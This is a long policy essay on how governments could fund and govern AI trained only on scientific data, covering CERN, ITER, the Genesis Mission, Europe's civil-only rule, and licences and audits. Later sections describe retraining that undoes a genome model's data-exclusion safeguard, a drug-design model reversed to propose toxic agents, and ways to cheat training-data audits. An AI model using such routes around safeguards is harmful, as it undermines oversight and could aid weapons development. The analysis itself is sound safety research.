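A data restriction is probably easier to maintain under a fixed charter than in a programme renewed each year. A state could write the restriction into an FRO's founding documents and funding agreement, and hire people who accept it. With most of the budget committed at the start, the organisation would not have to renegotiate its purpose each year to win more money. Genesis, by comparison, expanded to include veterans' health records and weapons challenges within its first year, as more agencies joined.

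But a charter holds only as long as the people who can change it choose to keep it. Convergent sits on its organisations' boards and helps to steer major changes of strategy, and a board under pressure to show results could decide that a general-purpose model was the quickest way to get them. Leadership can also change, and Convergent announced in November 2026 that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on 1 December and become an adviser. Convergent does have at least some record of taking risk seriously, having turned down three or four possible organisations because of the harm they might do, according to Convergent Research's *Get involved*.

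Milestone payments would give the state more control. An agency could make each payment depend on an inspection of the training data, so quarterly payments over three years would give it 12 chances to catch a violation. X-Labs could do this under its existing contracts, but the team's stated mission or milestones would have to include the restriction from the start, because the independence rules otherwise let the team change its technical approach without asking a parent institution.

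An ARPA-style programme depends heavily on its programme manager. A manager who believed the safety argument for science-only AI could require every team to train only on physical data, without first persuading a ministry. The next manager could drop the requirement just as easily, and managers usually stay for only a few years.

Neither design can control how other people use open data. A charter can stop an organisation from training its own model on social media, but a company could still add the organisation's protein measurements to a chatbot's training data. A licence could forbid this, though it would make the data less open, and somebody would have to enforce the licence after the organisation closed.

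## A CERN-style laboratory for scientific AI

Governments that want a restriction to outlast any one minister or board can write it into a treaty. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which 12 European countries founded in 1954 and 25 now support. Its founding members agreed to limit it to basic research and keep it out of military work. Many people in Europe have called for a "CERN for AI", but their proposals differ widely, and few would limit the laboratory to science.

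### How CERN pays for its machines

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the Council sets each member's share of the cost every three years, based on the country's average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist. Each member has one vote, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt the budget, so a country that votes against a budget still has to pay its share. A member that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote.

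According to CERN, its members are due to pay a total of CHF 1,232 million in 2026. Germany pays the largest share, at 20.4%, followed by the United Kingdom at 15.1% and France at 13.0%. Each member has one vote, including Estonia, which pays about CHF 2 million. Associate members such as India and Brazil add about CHF 44 million. The total annual budget is about CHF 1.3 billion, or $1.6 billion at $1.25 to the franc.

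A country that joins late must also pay towards the machines that the others have already built, and CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' bills. Slovenia, which became a full member in June 2025, paid CHF 4.1 million, or 1.25 times its yearly contribution (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*). The payment discourages countries from waiting until others have taken the risk. Setting the payment would be harder for an AI laboratory, because its older chips and models would lose value quickly.

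The steady income lets CERN build machines that cost several times its annual budget. The Large Hadron Collider, its main accelerator, cost roughly CHF 5 billion by the usual estimate. CERN estimates that the proposed successor, with a 91 km tunnel, would cost about CHF 15 billion, more than 11 times its annual budget. Most of that would come from the regular budget, but CERN would also need outside money, perhaps from the United States and private donors. The Council aims to be ready to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

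A frontier-scale scientific model, at $3 billion to $8 billion, would therefore cost about as much as a large accelerator. CERN's system can raise sums like that, but it normally takes a decade or more.

The convention also limits what CERN can do with the money. Its research must be "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", it must publish the results or make them generally available, and it must have "no concern with work for military requirements". A list of permitted activities confines it to high-energy particles and closely related work. Adding an unrelated field would require an amendment to the convention that every member accepts in writing. A data restriction protected in the same way would be much harder to remove than one in a grant agreement or a British call for proposals.

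### Four plans called a CERN for AI

The American research institute RAND found so many overlapping and competing descriptions of the idea that it sorted them into five concepts in *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025). The main proposals differ most in the goals they set for the laboratory.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build its own general-purpose AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The proposed institution would resemble CERN less than the name suggests. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as at an ARPA-style agency, while in-house teams did the sensitive work. The institution would publish its early models, license later ones to selected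 companies once they became too risky to publish, and run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access. CFG regards a focus on science as a weakness. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki) criticises earlier proposals for having "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia".

CAIRNE, a European association of AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE, wants a research network of centres of excellence across the continent and a large new central facility with "Google-scale" computing, as described in CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI*. In 2023, the association and euRobotics, a robotics group, asked for €100 billion over six years, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI moonshot proposal* (2023). The average per year would be about 12 times CERN's annual budget.

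CAIRNE's leaders stay closer to CERN's structure than CFG does. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to its treaty, its purely public funding, its independence from industry and from any single government, and its single site. They also credit its practice of bringing in scientists who later return home. But Hoos wants the new laboratory to serve industry and public administration too.

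The third proposal is about safety. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would order cloud companies to block any training run above a set size, and would restrict sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, and its scientists could go to prison for revealing classified work, so it could not be open like CERN. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal alongside a worldwide cap on training compute, meant to let the laboratory work without a race.

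MAGIC would nevertheless begin with something close to science-only AI. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific advances like AlphaFold's, from narrow systems that do specific research tasks. MAGIC would move on to general-purpose systems only if it could show that they were safe. They suggest limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, but Evo 2 took about twice that by the usual rule for estimating compute, so the limit would block a DNA model that has never learned from human writing. They say that narrow systems would be unaffected, but that would require an exemption based on training data, which inspectors would have to check all over the world.

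The European Commission's scientific advisers made the only major proposal limited to science. In 2024, they recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give academic researchers computing power, data and training. Science|Business reported that Hoos considered the plan too narrow and too easy for the Commission to implement by renaming existing programmes. A Commission source told the same outlet that governments would struggle to agree on one central site. The advisers wrote in Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* that they had found no consensus among scientists on whether the institute should have a central site.

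The advisers' plan for EDIRAS would restrict how AI is used but not the data it is trained on, so EDIRAS would not be science-only in the sense that matters for safety. They want it to support the humanities and social sciences as well, and they recommend public funding for AI research assistants, which usually contain a general-purpose model.

| | CFG | CAIRNE | MAGIC | EDIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
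| Budget | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | €100 billion over six years | None given | None given |
| Members | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | EU and like-minded countries | Open to all, perhaps led by the US and China | EU countries |
| Site | Central hub plus several computing sites | Central hub plus a network | One secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or fewer than ten linked ones | Spread across Europe |
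| Governance | Political board, with votes partly weighted by money | Treaty modelled on CERN's | Treaty, with restricted access to the research | Publicly funded EU institute |
| Control of the models | The institution publishes, licenses or keeps them, depending on risk | Unclear, though CERN's rules would favour publication | The consortium keeps them and shares the benefits | Unclear |
| Official response by late 2026 | The Commission uses the name for other schemes | The same | No government appears to have adopted it | The RAISE pilot has a similar distributed design |

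The Commission has shown more interest in the CERN name than in any of these designs. In February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris that she wanted to replicate CERN's success. The Commission has since described both the AI gigafactories and its research calls on AI for science as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens object that neither has anything in common with CERN. A Commission spokeswoman more or less conceded this in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, saying that the reference was symbolic and the initiative was normally for EU countries. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might therefore be excluded.

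### Where the comparison with CERN fails

CERN has never had a commercial rival, so if its next collider opens five years late, physicists wait and nobody takes the laboratory's place. An AI laboratory would start behind companies that spend far more than any treaty organisation. CFG's three-year data-centre budget is only a little over half of what OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 alone. A laboratory limited to science-only AI would not need to compete for customers, but it would still need the same chips and many of the same engineers.

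CERN's members can also share everything because the results have little direct commercial or military value. CERN's work has had commercial side effects, the biggest being the World Wide Web, but start-ups in its venture programme raised only CHF 5.6 million in 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub*. A leading general-purpose model could be worth billions to whoever controlled it, so CFG needs rules on licensing and different levels of membership.

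A model of quarks is about as easy to share as CERN's data, but a model that designs proteins has obvious value to drug companies, and perhaps to someone developing a biological weapon. Members might reasonably agree to publish physics models and restrict biology models, but they would have to negotiate what to restrict in each field.

Negotiating a CERN-style laboratory could also take too long. CERN's founders worked quickly by diplomatic standards, signing a preliminary agreement in February 1952 and bringing the convention into force in September 1954. If the largest AI training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would become nearly 70 times larger in the same amount of time.

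AI chips also need replacing much sooner than a collider does. The Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2008, and CERN expects an upgrade to deliver ten times as many collisions from around 2030. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. If two-thirds of their €25 billion for data centres went on chips, replacing them every four years would cost more than €4 billion a year, or about three times CERN's annual budget.

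CFG would avoid the delay of a treaty by setting up the laboratory as an EU Joint Undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC JU already has. Hoos and Irgens would probably reply that the treaty is what makes CERN independent and its funding stable. Both are right, but work can begin before a treaty is finished. CERN's founders used the 1952 agreement to set up a provisional council, which planned the laboratory while governments were still working on the convention. A group of states could do the same for AI, training narrow models on rented chips while their diplomats negotiated the treaty for a permanent laboratory.

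### ITER

ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can be a practical source of energy. Its seven members are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea. The project is far behind schedule and, like an AI laboratory, depends on technology that nobody has yet made work at the required scale.

The ITER reactor was due in 2016, and its members now expect full operation in 2039. The cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which relays an article in The Economist. Some of the delay comes from ordinary engineering trouble. During tests in 2021, engineers found leaks in a heat shield and traced them to cracks in its cooling pipes. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı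 ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that ITER decided to replace all 23 km of the piping and lifted out a section of the reactor already in place.

The rest comes from how the members contribute. Most provide parts instead of cash, and each insisted on making important ones. Six members therefore make the magnets, three share the exhaust system, and India and the United States divide the cooling system. This kept the money in each member's industry, but it left the project with many designs to fit together and many factories that could delay the others.

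An AI laboratory could easily repeat this mistake. One country might insist on supplying the chips, another on running the data centre and a third on preparing the data, and a late delivery from any of them would stop the training run. CERN's members mostly pay cash, so the laboratory can decide what to buy and from whom. A laboratory training a single model would benefit from that freedom even more than one building an accelerator.

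ITER also shows that a shared project can face delays when one large member cuts its funding. The United States roughly halved its planned payments in 2017 and 2018, and the project's director warned that late American components would delay the whole project, according to AFP's *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017). The White House proposed another cut for 2027, of 55%, to $77.5 million. Zhang reports that the White House called ITER "overbudget" and wanted to move the savings to domestic fusion technology. The cut, like the rest of the 2027 budget, is still a proposal.

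Private companies make such a cut easier to defend. Global private investment in fusion rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its first plasma by 2027, years before ITER's. Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, said in April that private capital was covering part of the gap left by proposed science cuts, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026). Fusion companies became serious competitors only after ITER had been under way for years, but an AI laboratory would face the same argument for cuts from the day it opened.

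### The case for trying anyway

The simplest reply is that sharing makes the cost bearable. If CERN's 25 members spent $8 billion over five years on one frontier-scale scientific model and split the bill using CERN's 2026 contribution scale, they would pay $1.6 billion a year in total, about as much as they now pay CERN. Germany's share would be about $327 million a year and Estonia's $2.7 million. None of the smaller members could afford such a model alone, and even Germany would pay only about a fifth of the total.

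Supporters also argue that a shared laboratory would bring talented people together. Scientists from across Europe spend time at CERN and take what they learn back to their institutions. In a 2025 survey of its alumni, 95% of 982 respondents said that their time there had helped their careers, though satisfied people are probably more likely to answer. Physicists go to CERN because its machines exist nowhere else. An AI laboratory with fewer chips than AI companies would have to attract people with something else, such as unusual data or the freedom to publish. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the laboratory to have a legal form that allows it to pay more than a normal public body.

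Rivals might not trust each other enough to share an AI laboratory, though ITER gives some reason for hope. Russia is under heavy EU sanctions, yet it still contributes 9.1% and supplies a large magnet coil and devices for heating the plasma, according to Mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026). But one reason the article gives is that ITER's rules don't allow the members to expel anyone. CFG wants its laboratory to be able to suspend and expel members, which seems wise because a hostile government could copy a model's weights far more easily than a fusion reactor.

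Governments would have less reason to worry about a rival having science-only AI, because a system that can't predict what people will say or do is of little use for propaganda or surveillance. CERN set a precedent in 1953, when nuclear physics was among the most sensitive subjects in the world. Its founders picked out the part they could safely share and left weapons work to national governments. They also agreed that no member would have to hand over information if it thought doing so would harm its security. An AI treaty could similarly start with mathematics, particle physics, fusion and weather, and leave out biology and general-purpose models.

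The weather centre ECMWF already works roughly like this, since its member states jointly fund AIFS. But AIFS is a small model, and the members get a better forecast every day for their money. It is much less clear what they would get from a frontier-scale model of mathematics or physics. Campaigners for a CERN for AI mostly want economic growth and independence from American companies, and have shown that they consider a science-only laboratory too unambitious. Governments might sign a treaty to create one more readily than any other treaty in this field, and then give the laboratory very little funding.

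CERN itself may provide the first test. In October 2026, it agreed to develop Flare, a foundation model for collider physics, with the French company Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The partners plan to train it on billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text, which would make it science-only AI in almost the strictest sense. They have not announced a budget or timetable.

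Particle physics is also one of the few sciences where measured data might be plentiful enough for a frontier-scale run. CERN holds about an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) of data from the Large Hadron Collider. If a model needed 1,000 bytes per token, that would make 1,000 trillion tokens, more than eight times the 117 trillion that a trillion-parameter model would use in the example run. Most collisions closely resemble others, though, so the useful variety is much smaller than the total. A very large model trained on this data would also not cover chemistry or medicine. CERN could probably justify such a model only if it found particles that the existing software misses.

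## Whether state programmes stay within science

A state programme for scientific AI can drift towards weapons, as when a model of metals helps to design a warhead, or towards people, as when a health model starts to predict which patients will lose their homes. Only the second gives the system a model of people. Someone worried only about AI deceiving its operators could accept the first, because a model of plutonium contains no information about them. But the two tend to happen together. Agencies that prepare for war also want to know what their adversaries intend, and the quickest tool for much of their work is a general-purpose model, which also models people.

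### How the Genesis list grew

Genesis's founders intended some of its work beyond science from the start, so that work isn't mission creep. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, lists stronger national security among the mission's aims and "national security sites" among its resources. The order also made expansion likely. Its six priority fields are all technical, such as biotechnology and semiconductors, but the president's science adviser had to collect further challenges from other agencies, and the Secretary of Energy has to revise the list every year. No clause limits the list to physical science or requires anyone to leave out data about people.

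The first list, in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, came out in February 2026. By July, more than 15 agencies had contributed to a second list, in the department's *Genesis Mission*. The table sorts the challenges in both lists by main purpose.

| Main purpose | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and nuclear security | 8 | 6 |
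| Other security | 0 | 3 |
| Health | 0 | 4 |
| Other science, energy and industry | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 33 |

Security's share of the list fell from 31% to 27%, so Genesis did not become more military by this measure. The count doesn't reflect funding, though, and the Defense Department is expected to contribute about 30% of the $5 billion that agencies have pledged.

The February challenges included tracing the origin of nuclear material, digitising the records of past weapons tests, and linking weapon design more closely to production. By July, the Department had merged some of these and added the design of whole weapons, both conventional and nuclear, aiming to cut development from years to months. The White House announcement listed this challenge under "Building American Industrial Strength", while the Department listed it under emerging threats. The other three new security challenges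 cover biological threats, flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure, and "space superiority", which mostly means engineering for NASA.

The bigger change is in health. Two of the four new challenges concern childhood cancer and drug discovery. A third would link genes, chemical exposures and lifestyle to chronic conditions, including autism and ADHD. The fourth would predict homelessness, suicide, frailty, cancer and heart disease among veterans. It builds on a partnership between the energy and veterans' departments that began in 2016. The partnership has already trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text, more than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Much of that text presumably records what patients told their doctors.

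Officials defend the veterans' work as preventive, since it could help doctors step in earlier and help people stay independent as they age. That is a good reason, which makes this kind of drift hard to stop. Few ministers would turn down a model that might prevent suicides to keep a programme's computers free of data about people.

The February list also included challenges that involve modelling people. One nuclear challenge would combine satellite images with public and government records to help officials investigate and prosecute people who might be spreading nuclear technology. Another would have an AI system read intelligence reports during a nuclear emergency.

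### The case for weapons work

Brandon Williams runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's weapons agency, and makes the fullest case for these uses in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. He argues that if the United States can quickly build a weapon to meet a new threat, its rivals have less to gain from inventing one. He sees this as a race for capabilities, not an arms race. He thinks AI can help design a warhead, but he distinguishes that from the decision to use one, which only the president may make. According to the July list, adversaries are trying to speed up their own weapons development and the United States "cannot risk falling behind".

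The deterrence argument is open to dispute, since a rival could respond to faster American weapons design by speeding up its own. Other security uses, such as spotting a secret weapons programme or getting help to the right place after a radiation leak, are easier to defend because they could save lives without adding to anyone's arsenal.

Weapons work also gives a programme a customer who can defend its budget. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Williams said that his agency, NNSA, had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it has to model thermonuclear explosions. Its support helped the simulation programme of the 1990s survive rising costs. Congress also gave NNSA money for AI in 2025, a year before both chambers rejected the main Genesis request. A science-only programme that excluded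 weapons work would lose this protection. ECMWF has managed without it, but its members get new forecasts several times a day.

### Commercial models in the weapons laboratories

US weapons laboratories have adopted general-purpose AI models, although weapons design looks like a natural use for a system that knows only physics, since the laboratories have decades of test and simulation data. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 national laboratory scientists access to its models and said that its staff with security clearance would review selected uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. By August, OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

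Williams describes how the laboratories used a commercial model on Venado, without naming its maker. An industry team spent most of a year installing it. Engineers then gave it the requirements for Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight, and it produced thousands of possible designs. Simulations on El Capitan narrowed these down, engineers refined the rest with the model, and people made the final choice. The agency then printed the 11-foot body in metal. Test vehicles usually cost $1 million to $2 million each, and Williams expects to cut the cost of each flight test perhaps tenfold. He has an interest in the project's success and does not compare the model with ordinary design software, so it is unclear how much the model added.

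Williams relies on industry for its speed. He told the audience at an Amazon event that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, and that an agency can't keep up if it takes five to seven years to buy something. He compared AI to a river, with industry in the fastest current and any organisation that builds its own separate system drifting towards the bank. A science-only model would be a separate system of this kind.

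Siva Rajamanickam, a researcher at Sandia, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often fall short on the agency's questions because their developers have no access to its specialised data. The three weapons laboratories responded by training their own prototype, also a language model, on data from all three sites. They wanted a model with more knowledge of weapons and had no reason to exclude knowledge of people.

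### Machines and models that change hands

Equipment can stop being used for science even when the programme that bought it hasn't changed its aims. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, spent its first year on open research, including work on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. In 2025, the laboratory moved it to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says this "was always" the plan and that it would install another machine for basic science in 2026. But after one year, scientists outside the weapons programme lost access to a computer big enough to train most narrow models. Venado has 2,560 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, and could have finished a training run the size of Evo 2's in about four weeks.

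China mixes civil and military research as a matter of policy. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and its supporters say it avoids paying twice for technology that industry and the armed forces both need. One example is the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, whose team did well in the 2026 round of CASP. A military university developed the centre's Tianhe-1A computer, and in 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the centre because it believed the machine had supported nuclear weapons work. The accusation comes from a rival government, and American laboratories also run civil and weapons research on related machines. If a science-only programme trains a model at a shared centre, the state can give others access to it.

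Copying a finished model is even easier. An air force can download ECMWF's AIFS as easily as a farmers' cooperative can. But the copy would still contain no information about people, so a restriction on training data remains much more effective than a restriction on use after a model changes hands.

### Europe's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe can fund only research that focuses exclusively on civil applications. Applicants declare that their project meets this rule. They may develop technology that an army could also use, as long as their own purpose is civil. The EU pays for military research through a separate defence fund.

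The civil-only rule does not exclude AI that models people. Under an earlier programme with the same rule, the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying to an automated border guard. The project was entirely civil but very far from science-only AI.

The rule itself may not last. In July 2025, the European Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034, worth about €175 billion, that would open the funding to research with both civil and military uses. The European Parliament and national governments must approve it. Supporters argue that drones, AI and quantum technology no longer divide neatly into civil and military kinds, and that Europe can't afford to fund them twice while Russia is at war with Ukraine. Japan moved in the same direction in March 2026. Both changes would weaken a long-standing use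 restriction openly, through the normal policymaking process.

### Designing pathogens without knowing about people

A scientific model can be harmful even if it is trained without data about people. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes a program, trained only on chemistry, that normally steered the design of new drugs away from toxic molecules. Urbina and colleagues reversed that goal, and in less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, and a high score doesn't prove that a molecule works or that anyone could produce it.

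In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used the Evo genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs produced viable viruses. Phages don't infect people and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The team trained the models further on related phages and started from a well-studied natural one, so this was much easier than designing a dangerous virus from scratch.

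Developers have mainly responded by excluding data. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model predicts those viruses poorly as a result. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues tested whether further training would undo this protection. They trained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of letters in its original training. The model became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Excluding data probably slows down a careless user but not a skilled one who has the weights and the public data.

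This result is less encouraging than the one for text, where O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining on hundreds of millions of tokens. One likely reason is that a viral genome is short and precise, whereas knowledge spread through documents takes more text to rebuild. The result matters for science-only AI because its supporters want to publish many of these models.

Access control is the main alternative. The Genesis order requires the Secretary of Energy to set up strict vetting of the platform's users and rules on classified data, privacy and exports. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, sees the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could help people do harm. In 2026, biosecurity researchers writing in *Science* proposed leaving most biological data open and controlling access to a small part, such as data on what makes a virus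 spread more easily. With access control, vaccine developers can still use the data they need. Genesis needs some of that data too, because its challenge on biological threats aims to recognise engineered pathogens that nobody has seen before.

The United States briefly had a reporting rule for such models. A 2023 order by President Biden covered models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. Evo 2 used about 20 times the biological threshold, but President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 appeared. The threshold was also a poor measure of danger, since a small model trained on dangerous viruses may pose more risk than a large one trained on plants.

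### Tools that could hold a restriction

None of the American, European, British, Japanese or Chinese programmes described so far has required an AI system to do without a human model, though a smaller programme may have done so unnoticed. Evidence on how well such a requirement would hold therefore comes from restrictions on other things, such as weapons research and medical knowledge.

| Tool | What an inspector could check | Who could undo it |
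|---|---|---|
| Founding charter | Budgets, partners and published projects | The members, or a higher authority |
| Grant conditions | The training data, before each payment | Whoever writes the next call |
| Training-data filter | Samples of the data, and the finished model's exam scores | Anyone who retrains the model |
| Licence | Very little, once users run the model themselves | The owner, or a powerful customer |
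| Audit | Training records and saved copies of the model | Whoever controls access to the site |

CERN has the best record of keeping to a charter. Its ban on military work has lasted more than 70 years. The treaty is hard to amend, members with weapons programmes already had other places to run them, and secret work would stand out because CERN must publish its results. CERN's new AI project will be a harder test because the ban does not bind Mistral, its partner on the Flare model. Mistral also works with the German defence company Helsing.

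German universities had much less success with the same idea. Bremen adopted a "civil clause" in 1986, promising to do only peaceful research, and dozens of universities followed. Most of the clauses are general statements of purpose with no inspector to check compliance, and universities disagree about whether a satellite or a new alloy counts as military. State governments can also override them. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to adopt such clauses in 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019. Bavaria banned them in 2024 and told its universities to cooperate with the armed forces where national security requires it. A state government could override a data restriction in a university's statutes just as easily, whereas changing one in a treaty would require several governments to agree.

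Grant conditions are easier to enforce because the funder can stop paying, but the Horizon Europe rule concerns the researchers' purpose, which an inspector has to take largely on trust. A condition on training data would be more concrete, and checking it for a narrow model could take a day. AIFS has a fixed list of inputs, such as wind and soil moisture, and an inspector can see that none of them contains conversations. The same is true of a collection of particle collisions or formal proofs.

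Text is much harder to check. Suppose that half of a 15-trillion-token collection deals with people and that a filter catches 99.9% of that half. The model would still train on 7.5 billion tokens about people, nearly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Filtering out medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, is easier. An inspector could also test the finished model by asking it to predict how people would answer a survey or behave in a negotiation. A low score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have abilities the test doesn't reveal. It would be better to train the model briefly on human writing and compare its progress with that of a new model of the same size. If it learned much faster, it had probably already learned something about people, although general skill at handling language could explain part of the difference.

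Licences have the worst record. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one into a military chatbot. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else because the weights were already public. Within days, it announced an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

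A supplier can enforce a licence more easily when it runs the model itself, but the customer may then object. In early 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down after the company asked for assurances that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he told Congress officials thought restrictions on the use of its products endangered national security. The designation took two legal forms, and the courts have split over them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge struck down one in August as "unlawful retaliation".

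In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the majority accepted that a supplier's limits on use can count as a supply-chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the decision. If the ruling stands, American suppliers will have good reason to avoid use restrictions in government contracts. A science-only model would avoid some of this conflict. Its limits don't change after purchase, and a Pentagon official who wants it to analyse intercepted phone calls can't get that ability by threatening the supplier.

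Audits could catch what the other tools miss, but nobody has tried one on a frontier-scale run for this purpose. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer hands over the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that the results match. The auditor can also test whether each copy has memorised the data supposedly used just before it was saved, because models temporarily memorise recent examples better than older ones. The method worked against several kinds of cheating on small models. It would be harder to catch a developer who added a small amount of extra data, and the auditor would need full access to the data, code and saved copies.

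Secrecy would make that access difficult in the programmes most likely to drift beyond science. The weapons laboratories trained their shared model by exchanging weights because they could not readily share the data, even with each other. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a classified cloud, built with Amazon, that will house its first Genesis work. A civilian inspector could easily examine a fusion model at Princeton, but would need a security clearance even to learn what data the models in that cloud were trained on.
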